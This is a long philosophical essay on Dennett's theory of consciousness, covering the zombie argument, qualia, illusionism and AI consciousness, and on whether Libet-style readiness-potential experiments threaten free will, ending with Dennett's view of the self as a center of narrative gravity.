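Dennett replied that Block had inflated differences of degree into a difference in kind. In Dennett's view, blindsight differs from ordinary sight only in how rich its contents are and how much influence they have. The super-blindsighter knows only that there is an X on his blind side, but he can also tell the size, color and typeface of an X on his sighted side. A fair test would give him as much detail on both sides. If he could tell at a glance that the X on his blind side was orange, italic and two inches tall, with a smudge on one arm, and still insisted that he had no visual experience of it, Dennett would suspect that the man was misusing words.

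Dennett also noticed that Block believed real blindsight patients who said they saw nothing. What a person says shows what she has access to, so Block was using access as his evidence about experience. Similarly, in the drill example, your only evidence that you experienced the noise before noon is your memory at noon, which your brain might have produced only at that moment. These problems make experience without access very hard to establish, but they don't rule it out, because something can exist even if we have no good way of detecting it.

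### The hard problem and the zombie argument

The philosopher David Chalmers presented the objection as a problem about explanation. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), he described several problems as "easy", such as explaining how the brain tells stimuli apart, integrates information, controls behavior or reports on its own states. Solving them could take a century or two, but we know what a solution would look like, because we can explain a function by finding a mechanism that performs it. The hard problem is to explain why performing these functions comes with any experience.

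Chalmers compared this with explaining genes. If someone agreed that DNA stores hereditary information and passes it on, but complained that nobody had explained how it is a gene, he would be confused, because a gene is just something that does those things. Someone who agrees that we have explained how the brain distinguishes and reports colors, but asks why we experience them, doesn't seem confused in this way. Chalmers therefore thought the workspace theory doesn't address the hard problem, since we can still ask why making information widely available in the brain should feel like anything. He thought the Multiple Drafts model mostly explains how people can report certain contents.

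*Function and Phenomenology* objects that Chalmers assumes from the outset that experience accompanies these functions, when it might be identical to them. If it is, there is no further question of why the two go together. This is a reasonable reply, but it needs some reason to believe that experience and the functions are identical, and Chalmers has an argument that they are not.

A zombie, in this argument, is a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a conscious person that has no experience at all. It walks, talks and complains of headaches, but there is nothing it is like to be one. Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, gave the argument in roughly these steps:

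1. We can conceive of zombies without contradicting ourselves.
2. If we can conceive of zombies, they are metaphysically possible, which means that they could have existed in some world, even if the laws of nature rule them out in ours.
3. If zombies are metaphysically possible, consciousness is not physical.
4. So consciousness is not physical.

Chalmers doesn't think zombies exist. He argues that if God could have made a world physically just like ours but without consciousness, then making all the physical things in our world was not enough to make it a conscious one.

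Materialists, who think that consciousness is physical, disagree about where the argument fails. Dennett rejected the first step, that we can conceive of zombies. Others accept that step but deny that it shows zombies are possible. Someone who knows no chemistry can imagine water without hydrogen, but no such water could exist. So a person can reject Chalmers's conclusion and still think that Dennett left something out.

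### What Dennett denied

John Searle and Galen Strawson complained more bluntly that Dennett denied something obvious. Searle pointed out that science often corrects appearances. For example, the sun seems to move across the sky because the Earth turns. He thought that science can't correct appearances this way with consciousness, because the appearance is the thing in question, so if it seems to you that you are in pain, you are in pain. Strawson called the denial of conscious experience the silliest claim anyone has ever made. Chalmers more politely listed Dennett among those who "deny the phenomenon," and contrasted experience with the vital spirit that biologists once used to explain life. Biologists could drop the vital spirit when they found a better theory, because they had supposed it existed only to explain something else, whereas experience is itself what a theory of consciousness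 has to explain.

In *Quining Qualia*, Dennett (1988) accepted that conscious experience is real and has properties. He also accepted that when something seems one way to a person rather than another, some property of what is happening inside her makes this true. He denied that any of these properties are qualia, which philosophers traditionally suppose to have four features. On this view, qualia are ineffable, meaning that you cannot convey to somebody else exactly how milk tastes to you. They are also intrinsic, so that the taste is what it is regardless of its causes and effects; private, because no outside test could reveal them; and known directly, without inference.

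Dennett thought that the everyday idea behind philosophers' definitions of qualia, and not just the definitions, was so confused that it was better to say there are no qualia at all. He also rejected the excuse that a modest notion of qualia is harmless. He wanted private, subjective properties to be "guilty until proven innocent", just as modern biologists may not casually appeal to a vital spirit.

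Strawson's complaint is unfair if it means that Dennett thought nobody feels pain. But Dennett did deny that pain has a felt quality beyond its effects on thought and behavior, and his critics think this quality is what makes pain matter.

### Taking people's word for how things seem

Dennett studied experience by treating what people say about it as evidence of how things seem to them. He called this heterophenomenology, which roughly means studying another person's experience from the outside. The researcher records what a person says and does, and interprets her words as expressing beliefs about her experience. The researcher then treats her as the authority on how things seem to her, without assuming that she is right about what is going on inside her, and tries to explain why she has these beliefs.

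For example, a person watching the color phi display says that a spot moved and turned from red to green on the way. The researcher accepts that it seemed so to her but doesn't conclude that anything in her brain moved or changed color. Dennett compared this with fiction. Readers don't ask how Dostoevsky knew that Raskolnikov's hair was light brown, because the novelist's word makes it so in the story. In *Get Real*, Dennett (1994) described heterophenomenology as an account of "believed-in entities," and only sometimes, and indirectly, of what is inside the person.

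Critics reply that this method collects the wrong data. They think that when someone says her tooth hurts, a science of consciousness should explain the hurting as well as her belief that it hurts. Dennett answered that the method already includes everything she can tell us. If she thinks part of her experience is impossible to describe, the researcher records that belief. If her experience has a feature she doesn't believe it has, she knows no more about that feature than anyone else does.

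This is a good defense of the method, which even a believer in qualia could use. But it doesn't show that explaining her belief that her tooth hurts leaves nothing else to explain. To show that, Dennett needed an argument against qualia themselves.

### The coffee tasters

Dennett's best-known argument against qualia is about two imaginary coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn, whose job is to keep the taste of Maxwell House coffee the same from year to year. Both loved the coffee when they started about six years ago, and now neither does. Chase says that it still tastes the same to him, but he has become a more sophisticated drinker and no longer likes that taste. Sanborn says that his standards haven't changed, but that something has gone wrong with his taste buds or another part of his perception, so the coffee no longer tastes to him the way it did.

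If there are qualia, it seems that Chase's quale (the singular of "qualia") might have stayed the same while his attitude to it changed, as he believes. But the quale might also have changed too slowly for him to notice while his standards stayed the same, or both might have changed a little. Chase cannot find out which happened by introspection, because he has to compare today's coffee with a memory, and memories change over time. For example, an adult who goes back to his old classroom may find the desks much smaller than he remembers.

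Other people can do somewhat better. If Chase cannot recognize a coffee again after a few minutes in a blind tasting, we should doubt his claim about six years. If physiologists find something wrong in the pathways from Sanborn's taste buds, that supports his story. But suppose a surgeon rewires Chase's taste buds so that sugar tastes salty, and Chase adapts until he talks and behaves exactly as he did before. Physiologists discover that his brain adapted by changing how it compares tastes with memories. Perhaps sugar still tastes salty to him and his memories have changed to match, or perhaps the comparison happens before the quale appears and sugar tastes sweet again. The physiological evidence and everything Chase says fit both stories. This is much like the dispute between the Orwellian and Stalinesque accounts of color phi.

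So if Chase's qualia are separate from his reactions to them, he does not know them directly. He knows that he used to enjoy the coffee and now doesn't, but he is only guessing whether his qualia or his reactions changed.

Chase could instead say that his reactions are part of the taste. In Dennett's story, his wife tells him not to be silly, because disliking the coffee changes the experience. People who call beer an acquired taste face the same choice. An experienced drinker might say that nobody learns to like the taste of the first sip, because beer tastes different once you enjoy it. But if enjoying a taste helps make it the taste it is, the taste is not intrinsic. It depends on how the drinker responds, just as a ten-dollar bill's value depends on people's willingness to accept it.

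Dennett concluded that the ordinary idea of "that taste" does not settle whether it includes our reactions, and that nothing can have all the features philosophers expected of qualia. He had a milder explanation of why experiences seem ineffable: he thought they are ineffable only in practice. For example, a bird book describes an osprey's cry as a series of short, cheeping whistles. This description rules out many sounds but leaves many others, so you learn far more when you hear the bird than you could from the book.

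The argument works well against qualia with all four features, but Chalmers uses the word only for the properties that characterize what it is like to be in a conscious state, and he leaves open whether they are intrinsic. Someone who uses the word this way can agree that Chase is a poor judge of how the coffee tasted six years ago, but Chase may still know how it tastes now.

Dennett anticipated this reply. He asked what follows from Chase's supposed knowledge of his present experience, since it doesn't help Chase decide whether the taste or his standards have changed. But if the coffee tastes bitter to Chase, he still knows something about his experience, even if he can't say whether it tasted less bitter before. The story of the coffee tasters shows that we know less about our experiences than we think, but it doesn't establish the claim Chalmers disputes, that the way coffee tastes is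 nothing more than its effects on us.

### Have philosophers really imagined zombies?

Dennett thought that people find zombies conceivable only because they don't imagine them properly. In *The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies*, Dennett (1995) discussed a train of thought he had tested on his students, in which zombies would pull their hands off hot stoves but wouldn't be upset by memories of pain or have sexual fantasies. This contradicts the definition of a zombie as something that behaves exactly as a person does. A zombie must therefore dread the dentist, or at least do everything people do when they dread the dentist, including lying awake and talking about it.

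To guard against this mistake, Dennett invented the "zimbo," a zombie that has information about its own internal states and can reflect on them. Any zombie that behaved just like us would have to be a zimbo, since we could ask it what it was like to answer the previous question, and it would have to answer as we do. It would believe that it had qualia and wonder why pain has to hurt. According to Chalmers's argument, it would be wrong, though neither it nor we could ever find out.

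Dennett used the same idea to explain why pain is so awful for creatures like us. In a simple animal, a signal of damage may lead straight to withdrawal. A person can override the signal if other contents in her brain compete strongly enough, as when she holds on to a hot dish to avoid dropping it on a child. The struggle leaves her with memories, complaints, new resolutions and reflections on how bad it was. Dennett thought that the "conscious feelings themselves" consist of many such effects, and that nothing remains to be explained once we have explained them all.

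Dennett thought that consciousness, like health, isn't an extra part that we could remove. He compared believing in zombies to believing that we could take away a person's health while leaving every part of her body working perfectly. Somebody who thought this was possible might ask what health is for, since the body could do everything without it.

Chalmers can accept that many people imagine zombies carelessly. A zombie by definition already has all the functions of a zimbo, and he thinks we can coherently suppose that something has all of them but no experience. In comparing consciousness with health, Dennett also assumes what he needed to show. Almost everyone agrees that a body that works perfectly is healthy, but people disagree about whether having all the right functions is enough for consciousness.

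But this reply implies that a zombie twin of Chalmers would write the same papers about the hard problem and be just as sure that it was conscious. Since physical processes without experience are enough to produce the twin's papers, it is hard to see what experience contributes to Chalmers's. Chalmers answers that his experience gives him direct evidence that he is conscious, which his twin lacks, but this evidence seems to make no difference to anything he says. I don't think this proves that zombies are inconceivable, but it is a good reason to be suspicious of an intuition that a creature without experience would express just as confidently.

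### Illusionism

Dennett later accepted the name illusionism for his view. Keith Frankish had done much to develop this position. Illusionists hold that experience seems to have private, intrinsic qualities but does not. They don't deny that people see, feel pain or fall in love. Similarly, a stage magician who seems to saw an assistant in half really does something on stage, but not what the audience thinks.

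Dennett's favorite comparison for consciousness was a computer desktop. You drag a file into a folder on the screen, although there is no folder inside the machine. The picture is useful because it lets you control the computer without knowing how it works. He thought our brains similarly give us a simplified picture of their own activity, and we mistake features of the picture for special properties of experience. In *Get Real*, Dennett himself noted a weakness in this comparison. A desktop presents things to a user, but the brain has no user inside it to look at the picture. So the illusion has to consist in what the whole person believes and is disposed to say and do.

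Searle's and Strawson's objection applies again here, because an illusion seems to be a kind of experience. If you merely seem to see a red patch, there is still something it is like for you. Illusionists reply that for something to seem red is for the brain to represent it as red, with certain effects on thought and behavior, and that this requires no inner redness. Critics respond that this again explains how the brain represents things, but not why doing so feels like anything.

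It isn't clear how either side could persuade the other. In *The Zombic Hunch*, Dennett described the feeling that there must be a real difference between us and zombies as "almost entirely a-rational, insensitive to argument." He did not expect that refuting such feelings would be enough to get rid of them. But illusionists still need to explain in detail why brains like ours produce the belief in qualia, and scientists can work on that. Chalmers agrees that the question is important. If scientists could fully explain the belief without mentioning qualia, we would have less reason to trust it. Nobody has such an explanation yet, so the case for illusionism depends partly on future research.

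### The dispute over functionalism in 2026

Philosophers and scientists still disagree about functionalism, and artificial intelligence has made the question more urgent. In *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be* (*Nature*), Seth, Block and Tononi (2026) argued that consciousness differs from intelligence, that there are good reasons to doubt that computation is enough for consciousness, and that on some theories consciousness depends on what a system is made of. In *Unconscious by default*, published in December 2026, the neuroscientist Steve Fleming objected that they define intelligence as "doing, or performing functions," so that anything a machine can do counts as intelligence and never as evidence of consciousness. He thinks experiments should decide whether the functions linked to human consciousness need biology, and he suspects that the idea of a consciousness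 separate from all behavior and function may be abandoned, as the vital spirit was. Fleming's objection is strong against the first argument, but he did not try to answer the other two.

### What free will needs

The woman with two job offers compares the salaries, thinks about her elderly father and decides to go abroad. If her father had been seriously ill, she would have stayed. To decide this way, she needs to take in reasons, weigh them and act on the result. This is close to Block's definition of access consciousness, which he agrees is a matter of function. So Dennett and his critic can agree about what her control consists in while disagreeing about whether there is more to her experience.

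Someone might still argue that people need felt experience to have this control. A thirsty blindsight patient will not reach for a glass of water on his blind side, and several writers inferred that experience must help people use information rationally. Block thought they drew this conclusion too quickly. The patient lacks both experience of the glass and access to information about it, and the missing access is enough to explain why he does not reach.

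Experience could still help to produce access in humans. Block (2001), in *Paradox and cross purposes in recent work on consciousness*, distinguished functionalists, who identify consciousness with a role, from those who identify it with the biological process that fills the role. He had earlier compared experience to the water in a hydraulic computer. The machine stops if you drain the water, though an electrical computer might do the same calculations without it. If human brains are like this, the woman could not have weighed her job offers without experience. But she would still be responsive to reasons because of what her brain did with them, and another kind of agent might do the same in another way.

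Her zombie twin, if there could be one, would weigh the same reasons and make the same choice. Many people would hesitate to call the twin free, probably because they think nothing could matter to it. They may also think it could not deserve to suffer for what it did, since it could not suffer. These are reasons to think experience matters for the value of a life, and perhaps for blame, but they don't show that the twin has less control over its actions than she does over hers.

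Free will would be more seriously threatened if experience had no effects. The woman may think she nearly stayed because she dreaded being lonely. If the physical processes in her brain would have led to the same choice without any feeling of dread, as the zombie argument suggests, she may be wrong. Dennett's theory avoids this problem because it treats her dread as part of the activity that shapes her decision. Block's theory also avoids it, if experience is a biological process that helps produce her decision. A compatibilist therefore has a reason to want feelings to affect what people do, but does not have to agree with Dennett that qualia are an illusion.

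## Do brain recordings show that we decide before we are conscious of deciding?

Conscious thoughts and feelings can affect an action only if they occur before it is too late to change it. In the early 1980s, the physiologist Benjamin Libet tried to measure when people become conscious of wanting to move. He found that brain activity leading up to the movement began about a third of a second before they became conscious of wanting to move. Many people took this to mean that our brains make our decisions and we find out afterwards.

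### Wrist movements and a fast clock

In 1965 Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke discovered the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity over the scalp that can start a second or more before a person moves of her own accord. That seemed surprisingly long, and Libet wondered whether people also become aware of intending to move that early.

Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, tested six college students but reported results from five, because one student's brain signals were too weak for much of her data to be usable. Each student watched a spot of light travel around a small screen marked like a clock face. The spot went around once every 2.56 seconds, so each "second" marked on the dial lasted about 43 milliseconds. The student waited for one full turn and then, whenever she felt like it, quickly flexed the fingers or wrist of her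 right hand. The researchers asked the students not to plan when to move but to "let the urge to act appear on its own." After each movement, the student reported where the spot had been when she first became aware of wanting to move.

Electrodes on the forearm recorded when the muscle became active, and electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential. This signal is too faint to measure reliably in a single trial, so the researchers lined up the scalp recordings from 40 movements at the moment the muscle became active and averaged them.

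When the students said they had planned none of the 40 movements, the readiness potential began on average 535 milliseconds (Libet usually rounded this to 550) before the muscle became active. When they remembered planning some, it began about a second before. But by their own reports, the students wanted to move only about 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active. Even for the unplanned movements, then, the readiness potential began roughly 350 milliseconds before the reported intention.

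Libet and his colleagues also gave the students a weak pulse on the hand at random moments and asked them when they had felt it. On average, the students placed the pulse about 50 milliseconds too early. If they made the same error about their intentions, they became aware of wanting to move only about 150 milliseconds before the muscle became active, rather than the 200 they reported. This would widen the gap between the start of the brain activity and their awareness of wanting to move.

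Five people is a very small sample. Braun, Wessler and Friese (2021) pooled later experiments in *A Meta-analysis of Libet-style Experiments* and found the same order of events on average. But only a handful of the experiments had measured the most important interval, between the start of the brain activity and the reported intention, and its length remained uncertain.

### From the timings to the will

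Libet later set out the reasoning in a paper with the neuroscientist Patrick Haggard. If the intention had come before the readiness potential, it could have started the brain's preparations. Since it came afterwards, they argued, it must be a consequence of brain activity "rather than the cause of it," which would rule out conscious free will.

This conclusion does not follow, because a consequence of one event can be the cause of another. The middle domino in a row falls because the first one fell, and it still knocks over the last. The students reported intentions at times before their muscles became active, so the timings allow the intentions to have caused the movements. The timings are evidence only against the idea that a conscious intention starts the process without any earlier brain activity, which compatibilists never needed. *Fear of Mechanism*, a compatibilist essay on Libet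 and other scientists who write about the will, calls it unsurprising that unconscious brain processes come before conscious acts.

A more worrying interpretation is that the student became aware of the decision too late to affect it. The psychologist Daniel Wegner drew on Libet's results in claiming that conscious will is an illusion. This interpretation assumes that the brain has already decided to move when the readiness potential begins, and that the clock report shows when the person became conscious of the decision.

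Even if both are true, the result might not apply to the decisions we care about most. Libet and his colleagues wrote in 1983 that their evidence did not exclude conscious control when someone deliberates before acting. For the woman with two job offers, a third of a second when she signs would hardly matter. *The performance of mind* argues that the students had already consciously decided to move at some point when they agreed to take part, and that at most their awareness of exactly when came late. But Libet and his colleagues also suggested extending the result to other spontaneous acts, and much of what we say and do is fairly spontaneous.

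### The conscious veto

Libet himself did not conclude that we have no free will. He thought that our brains start actions unconsciously but that we can consciously stop them. His students told him that they had sometimes felt an urge to move, suppressed it and waited for another. They became aware of an urge 150 to 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active, which he thought left time for a conscious veto.

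The veto might have unconscious causes too, but Libet later proposed that it "may not require or be the direct result of preceding unconscious processes." He argued that no theory of mind and brain logically requires such processes and that no experiment had found them. He feared that we would be "essentially sophisticated automatons" if our conscious feelings had no power over what we do. *Fear of Mechanism* objects that a lack of evidence against an independent veto is not evidence for one.

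Dennett objected that a veto would need its own preparation. If the brain takes several hundred milliseconds to produce a conscious decision to move, it should take about as long to produce a conscious decision not to. The veto would then have to begin before the person was conscious of the urge it was supposed to stop. This was especially hard for Libet to deny, because he had hypothesized that the brain needs a substantial period of activity, perhaps half a second, to produce any conscious experience. He would have to make an exception for the veto, and the only reason for it seems to be that free will would otherwise lack the independence he wanted.

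Some evidence supports Dennett here. *There Is No Free Won't* (Filevich, Kühn and Haggard, 2013) found that brain activity before people chose whether to act or hold back was related to which they chose. Other experiments suggest that people can no longer cancel a self-initiated movement in about the last 200 milliseconds before it begins. By Libet's figures, people become aware of the urge to move at about that time or a little later. However, the cancellation experiments used an external signal to tell people to stop, and noticing the signal takes time. Someone who stops of her own accord may be able to do so later.

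People plainly can restrain themselves, and none of this shows otherwise. A compatibilist can accept that self-control has unconscious causes, as long as it responds to good reasons for stopping.

### What does the clock report measure?

Dennett's main reply was that reading the clock requires a judgment. The student has to judge where the spot was when she felt the urge, and different parts of her brain handle the spot and the urge. Dennett and Kinsbourne argued that Libet treated this judgment as the time when the intention arrived in the Cartesian Theater and met the image of the spot. If there is no such place, Libet compared a brain event with the brain's own estimate of when something happened. That estimate, like the date on one of the letters to Calcutta, need not match any time of arrival.

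In earlier work, Libet had found that he needed to stimulate the brain's touch area for at least 500 milliseconds before a person felt anything. According to *Decoding time from space*, a review of the clock method, he concluded that our experience of an event lags about half a second behind it, but that we experience the event as happening when it really did. So Libet had already accepted a similar distinction, between the time at which something seems to happen and the time at which the brain produces the experience. It is hard to see why he should have trusted people's timing of their urges any more than their timing of touches.

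Libet also asked his students to report when they had actually moved. On average, they gave a time 86 milliseconds before the muscle became active. Libet suggested they were aware of the brain's command to the muscle, not of the movement itself. He may be right, but that means we can't take even the time of a movement directly from their clock readings.

Later experiments give more reason to doubt people's reports of when they decided. Lau, Rogers and Passingham (2007) found that magnetic stimulation of the frontal cortex shortly after a movement shifted the time at which people reported intending to move. Banks and Isham (2009) played a tone just after people pressed a button, and found that the later the tone came, the later people said they had decided to press. People seem to infer the time of a decision partly after the fact, as they do the path of the spot in color phi. These results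 fit Dennett's view well, but they also fit the view that each intention becomes conscious at an exact moment and people are poor at judging when.

Timing mistakes could account for Libet's whole result only if the students had placed their intentions about 350 milliseconds too late. They misjudged taps on the hand by only about 50 milliseconds, and placed them too early. Libet acknowledged, however, that researchers know when they delivered a tap but have no independent record of when an urge began. He also considered whether the conscious urge started earlier but left no memory of its first part, and answered that this idea had no experimental support and could not then be tested. As with color phi, Dennett thought there might be no fact about whether this Orwellian explanation is correct.

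This reply depends on Dennett's theory of consciousness. If ignition makes a content conscious, scientists can sensibly ask whether the intention ignited before or after the readiness potential began, even if a clock is a poor way to find out.

Dennett applied the same idea to deciding. In *Freedom Evolves* he argued that a decision is something a whole person does and can be spread out over time. The review of the book in American Scientist (2003) compares this with the murder of the American senator Huey Long, who died a day and a half after he was shot. The murder need not have taken place at one exact moment.

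The comparison is good, but it has limits. Long was certainly not murdered on the Saturday. Similarly, if everything that fixed a student's choice happened before she was aware of it, the fact that decisions take time would not make her awareness part of the decision. Dennett's defense therefore also needs some evidence that the early brain activity does not determine the choice.

### Grey Walter's slide projector

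In *Consciousness Explained*, Dennett told a story that seems to offer a way to test the timing of decisions without a clock. The British neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter had patients with electrodes in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. He gave them a button for moving through a set of slides at their own pace, but the button did nothing. The projector advanced when the electrodes picked up the burst of brain activity that came before a press. The patients were startled. They said the slide changed just as they were about to press the button but before they had decided to, and they worried that they would now press it and skip a slide.

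Grey Walter described this experiment in a 1963 talk to the Osler Society in Oxford but never published it. That talk is our only source, so nobody can check how many patients took part, how long before the button press the slides changed, or how often the projector advanced when a patient did not want to see the next slide.

If the experiment happened as described, it shows that a machine can act on our preparations to move before we finish moving. But it would not show that the patients' decisions came too late. A person who presses a button expects to feel the press and then see the result. If the result comes first, it will surprise her whether or not she had already decided to press. The patients also said they were "about to" press, which suggests that they had some awareness of what they were going to do.

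### An urge or a decision?

The American philosopher Alfred Mele gave a simpler reply to Libet that doesn't depend on any theory of consciousness. In *Effective Intentions* (2009) and other works, he pointed out that wanting to do something is different from deciding to do it. A man in a meeting may feel an urge to look at his phone but not look. Mele thought that the early part of the readiness potential might reflect an urge, or a process that could lead to one, and that the decision might come only later, at about the time the students reported.

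Libet's own paper gives this some support. He and his colleagues described the experience to the students as an "urge," "intention" or "decision" to move, and the students usually settled on "wanting" or "urge." Some of their urges led to no movement. Libet could not tell whether a readiness potential came before those urges, because he used the muscle's activity to choose which stretches of the brain recording to average. So we don't know from his experiment how often the early activity occurs without a movement, and if that happens often, the activity can hardly be a decision to move.

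Mele also used reaction times. When people had agreed to press a button as soon as they heard a signal, their muscles became active on average about 231 milliseconds after it. They must have heard the signal and formed the intention to press within that time. If an intention to move now takes less than 231 milliseconds to produce a movement, it would be odd for Libet's students to have formed theirs 550 milliseconds beforehand. The comparison isn't perfect, since the brain may respond to a signal by a faster route than it uses for spontaneous movements, but it makes it more plausible that the students formed their intentions later.

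In *Cortical Movement Preparation Before and After a Conscious Decision to Move*, Trevena and Miller (2010) tested the idea more directly. They asked people to wait for a tone before deciding whether to tap a key. Before the decision, the electrical build-up was no stronger when people went on to tap than when they did not. It therefore looked more like general readiness, or attention to the task, than a decision.

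Mele gave a similar answer to experiments that predict choices much earlier. Soon and colleagues (2008) used brain scans to predict, several seconds before a person reported deciding, which of two buttons she would press. Their predictions were right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A slight bias toward one button would be enough to explain that accuracy.

### Noise that crosses a threshold

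Mele accepted that the readiness potential might reflect a process that begins about half a second before the movement. Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene questioned even that in *An Accumulator Model for Spontaneous Neural Activity Prior to Self-initiated Movement* (2012). They proposed that brain activity drifts up and down at random, and that a person in Libet's experiment moves when the activity crosses a threshold.

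In their model, the activity *x* changes over each short interval *dt* according to this equation:

*dx = (I − kx) dt + cξ√dt*

The constant *I* is a weak push toward moving, which we can think of as the effect of having agreed to move at some point. *kx* is a leak that pulls the activity down more strongly the higher it gets, *ξ* is a random number, and *c* sets the size of the random fluctuations. The researchers used 0.11 for *I*, 0.5 for *k* and 0.1 for *c*. Without the fluctuations, the activity would settle where the push and the leak balance, at 0.11 divided by 0.5, or 0.22. The threshold is 0.298, so the push would never produce a movement without a random rise.

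To see why this would look like a readiness potential, imagine a river that rises and falls irregularly and floods a meadow whenever it tops its bank. If you average its levels over the days before each of a hundred floods, you get a smooth curve that climbs to the top of the bank. But the start of the climb doesn't mark the day something began to cause the floods, because on many other days the river reached the same level and then fell again. You left those days out because no flood followed. Libet likewise averaged only recordings that ended in a movement.

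Libet and his colleagues considered a model of this kind in 1983. They argued that something would still have to push the random process toward the threshold when the averaged readiness potential began, and that this push would be the unconscious start of the act. But the river example shows that the average can begin to rise without anything special happening at that time.

If the activity drifts, it should sometimes be close to the threshold by chance, and a person told to move at that moment should respond faster. Schurger and his colleagues tested this by playing clicks at unpredictable times while people waited to move spontaneously, and asking them to press a button as fast as possible when they heard one. The fastest responses did follow a slow build-up that had started before the click.

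If the model is right, the commitment to move comes when the activity crosses the threshold, perhaps 150 milliseconds before the muscle activates. This is close to when Libet's students reported their intentions, so the main evidence for an early unconscious decision disappears. That helps Dennett's defense of free will but gives little support to his theory of consciousness. A sharp threshold fits the ordinary idea that we decide at a moment better than the idea that decisions are spread out over time. A compatibilist could also use Schurger's reply to Libet without relying on the Multiple Drafts model.

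Random noise seems harmless as the source of an act in Libet's task, though one might worry that it makes the act no freer than an unconscious decision would. The students had no reason to move at one moment instead of another, and the researchers had told them not to plan, so it made sense to leave the timing to chance. The worry would be serious if people chose their careers this way.

### Choices that matter

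In *Neural Precursors of Decisions That Matter* (2019), Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues compared arbitrary choices with consequential ones. They showed people the names of two charities and asked them to choose one by pressing a button. In some trials, the choice could decide which charity received a $1,000 donation. In others, both charities would receive $500 whatever the person chose. The movements were the same, but only the first kind of choice gave people a reason to prefer one button.

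The researchers found a clear readiness potential before the arbitrary choices and little or none before the consequential ones. They suggested that noise has more influence on a decision when people have no reason to prefer one option, and that the values people assign to the options drive the decision when they care about the outcome.

This is probably the most important result for the debate about free will, because it suggests that we can learn very little from Libet's method about the choices for which we hold people responsible. It doesn't prove that conscious thought controls those choices, since some other unconscious activity that scalp electrodes don't detect might settle them early. But anyone who believes that it does needs evidence other than the readiness potential.

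### Interrupting people before they move

Researchers have recently tried to avoid the clock by interrupting people and asking whether they were about to act. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, asked people to wait about three seconds and then press a key whenever they liked. In some trials a tone sounded before they pressed, and they had to hold still and say whether they had been preparing to move.

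An earlier study of this kind had found a build-up like the readiness potential only before tones at which people said they were preparing to move. Gavenas and colleagues suspected that it had included trials in which people were already too close to moving to stop. They separated out the trials in which people pressed the key within 200 milliseconds of the tone despite the instruction. Among the 20 participants with a visible readiness potential, brain activity before the tone in the remaining trials was the same whether or not they said they had been preparing. The data favored "no difference" by about eleven to one. When the researchers put the excluded trials back in, the build-up seemed to reappear.

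They then simulated several explanations. If the readiness potential began with an unconscious decision, there should have been more build-up before the tones at which people reported preparing, but there was not. The only simulation that matched the recordings combined random drift in the activity, as in Schurger's model, with the assumption that people base their answers on whether the activity keeps rising during the 200 milliseconds after the tone.

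This result fits Dennett's view of probes well, since people's answers may depend on what their brains do after the tone, but the evidence for the last step comes from a model of a very simple task. Other researchers have argued that a version of the model in which activity rises steadily, at a speed that varies from trial to trial, can also reproduce the shape of the readiness potential. However, that version did not match people's answers in this experiment.

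Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard (2026), in *Action fluency and conscious intention*, used a more natural task. They gave people a category, such as animals, and a minute to type as many examples as they could. Between words, the researchers sometimes played a tone and asked participants whether they had been about to type the next one. Those who said yes had to name the word. The researchers estimated from each person's typing when the next word would have come. In two experiments with a total of 51 people, participants became more likely than not to report an intention about 1.1 seconds before that time in one experiment and 1.3 seconds in the other, far earlier than the 200 milliseconds in Libet's experiment.

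Huang and colleagues explain the difference by supposing that an intention has two thresholds. When preparation passes the lower one, people can report an intention if asked. They notice it unprompted only when preparation passes the higher one, shortly before they act, and Libet's students would have reported this later moment. This is close to what Dennett would expect, because the time at which an intention seems to become conscious depends on how and when we ask about it. But the tasks are also very different. Someone who has just thought of "giraffe" has a specific plan well before her fingers move, while Libet asked his students not to plan.

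Unlike Gavenas and colleagues, they found that a signal like the readiness potential was stronger before the tones at which people reported an intention. This could mean that the signal is related to awareness, but the difference could also be due to timing. Those tones came on average about 1.1 seconds before the expected next word, and the others about 1.4 seconds before it. People who were closer to typing would have been further along in their preparations, whatever they were aware of. There was also modest evidence that the side of the brain controlling the hand people were about to use had already become more active. So although people were aware of their intentions much earlier than Libet thought, some preparation still seems to have come before awareness.

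Further results of this kind could count against Dennett's view that there is no single moment at which an intention becomes conscious. That view would be hard to maintain if clocks, tones and other methods all gave the same moment, and the same brain event always marked it. At present, the times these methods give differ by about a second.

Dennett's defense of free will would be harder to maintain if scientists could reliably predict important choices before people had begun to consider their reasons, and if changing those reasons then made no difference. The most impressive predictions so far come from Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011), who recorded individual neurons in epilepsy patients. With 256 neurons, they could detect a coming decision to press a button with more than 80% accuracy about 700 milliseconds before the patients reported it. Gavenas and colleagues think a network of simulated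 neurons with randomly drifting activity can account for recordings like these. In any case, the patients were choosing only when to press a button, and they had no reason to prefer one moment to another.

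## If there is no inner decider, who makes the decision?

The woman with two job offers would say that she decided to accept the one abroad. But Dennett thought that decisions come from many processes competing in the brain, with no inner commander in charge. If so, it may seem that a decision happened inside her without anybody making it. Dennett needed to explain what "she" refers to and how she could be the one who decided.

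### The self as a center of gravity

*The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity* (Dennett, 1992) compares a self to an object's center of gravity. A center of gravity is an abstraction that physicists use to predict what objects will do. It has a location but no mass or color, and nobody will find one by taking a chair apart. It can also explain why things happen. "Because its center of gravity is so low" can be as good an explanation of why a lamp doesn't tip over as "because it's nailed to the table."

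Dennett thought a neuroscientist would be making a mistake by announcing that a particular brain cell was the self. An engineer would make the same kind of mistake by saying that an iron atom in a machine's crankshaft was the machine's center of gravity, even if the two followed exactly the same path. If three people are sitting on a park bench, we can say there are three selves on the bench, but we can't keep locating the selves more precisely.

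Dennett called the self a center of *narrative* gravity because it helps us make sense of a life story. We understand ourselves and other people by telling stories in which a single character believes, wants and does things, and the self is that character. Unlike questions about real objects, some questions about fictional characters have no answer. Conan Doyle never tells us whether Sherlock Holmes had a mole on his left shoulder blade, so there is no fact about it. Dennett thought that selves are also partly unsettled and become more definite as people live and reinterpret their lives. On this view, there may have been no fact about whether the woman was adventurous until she had to choose.

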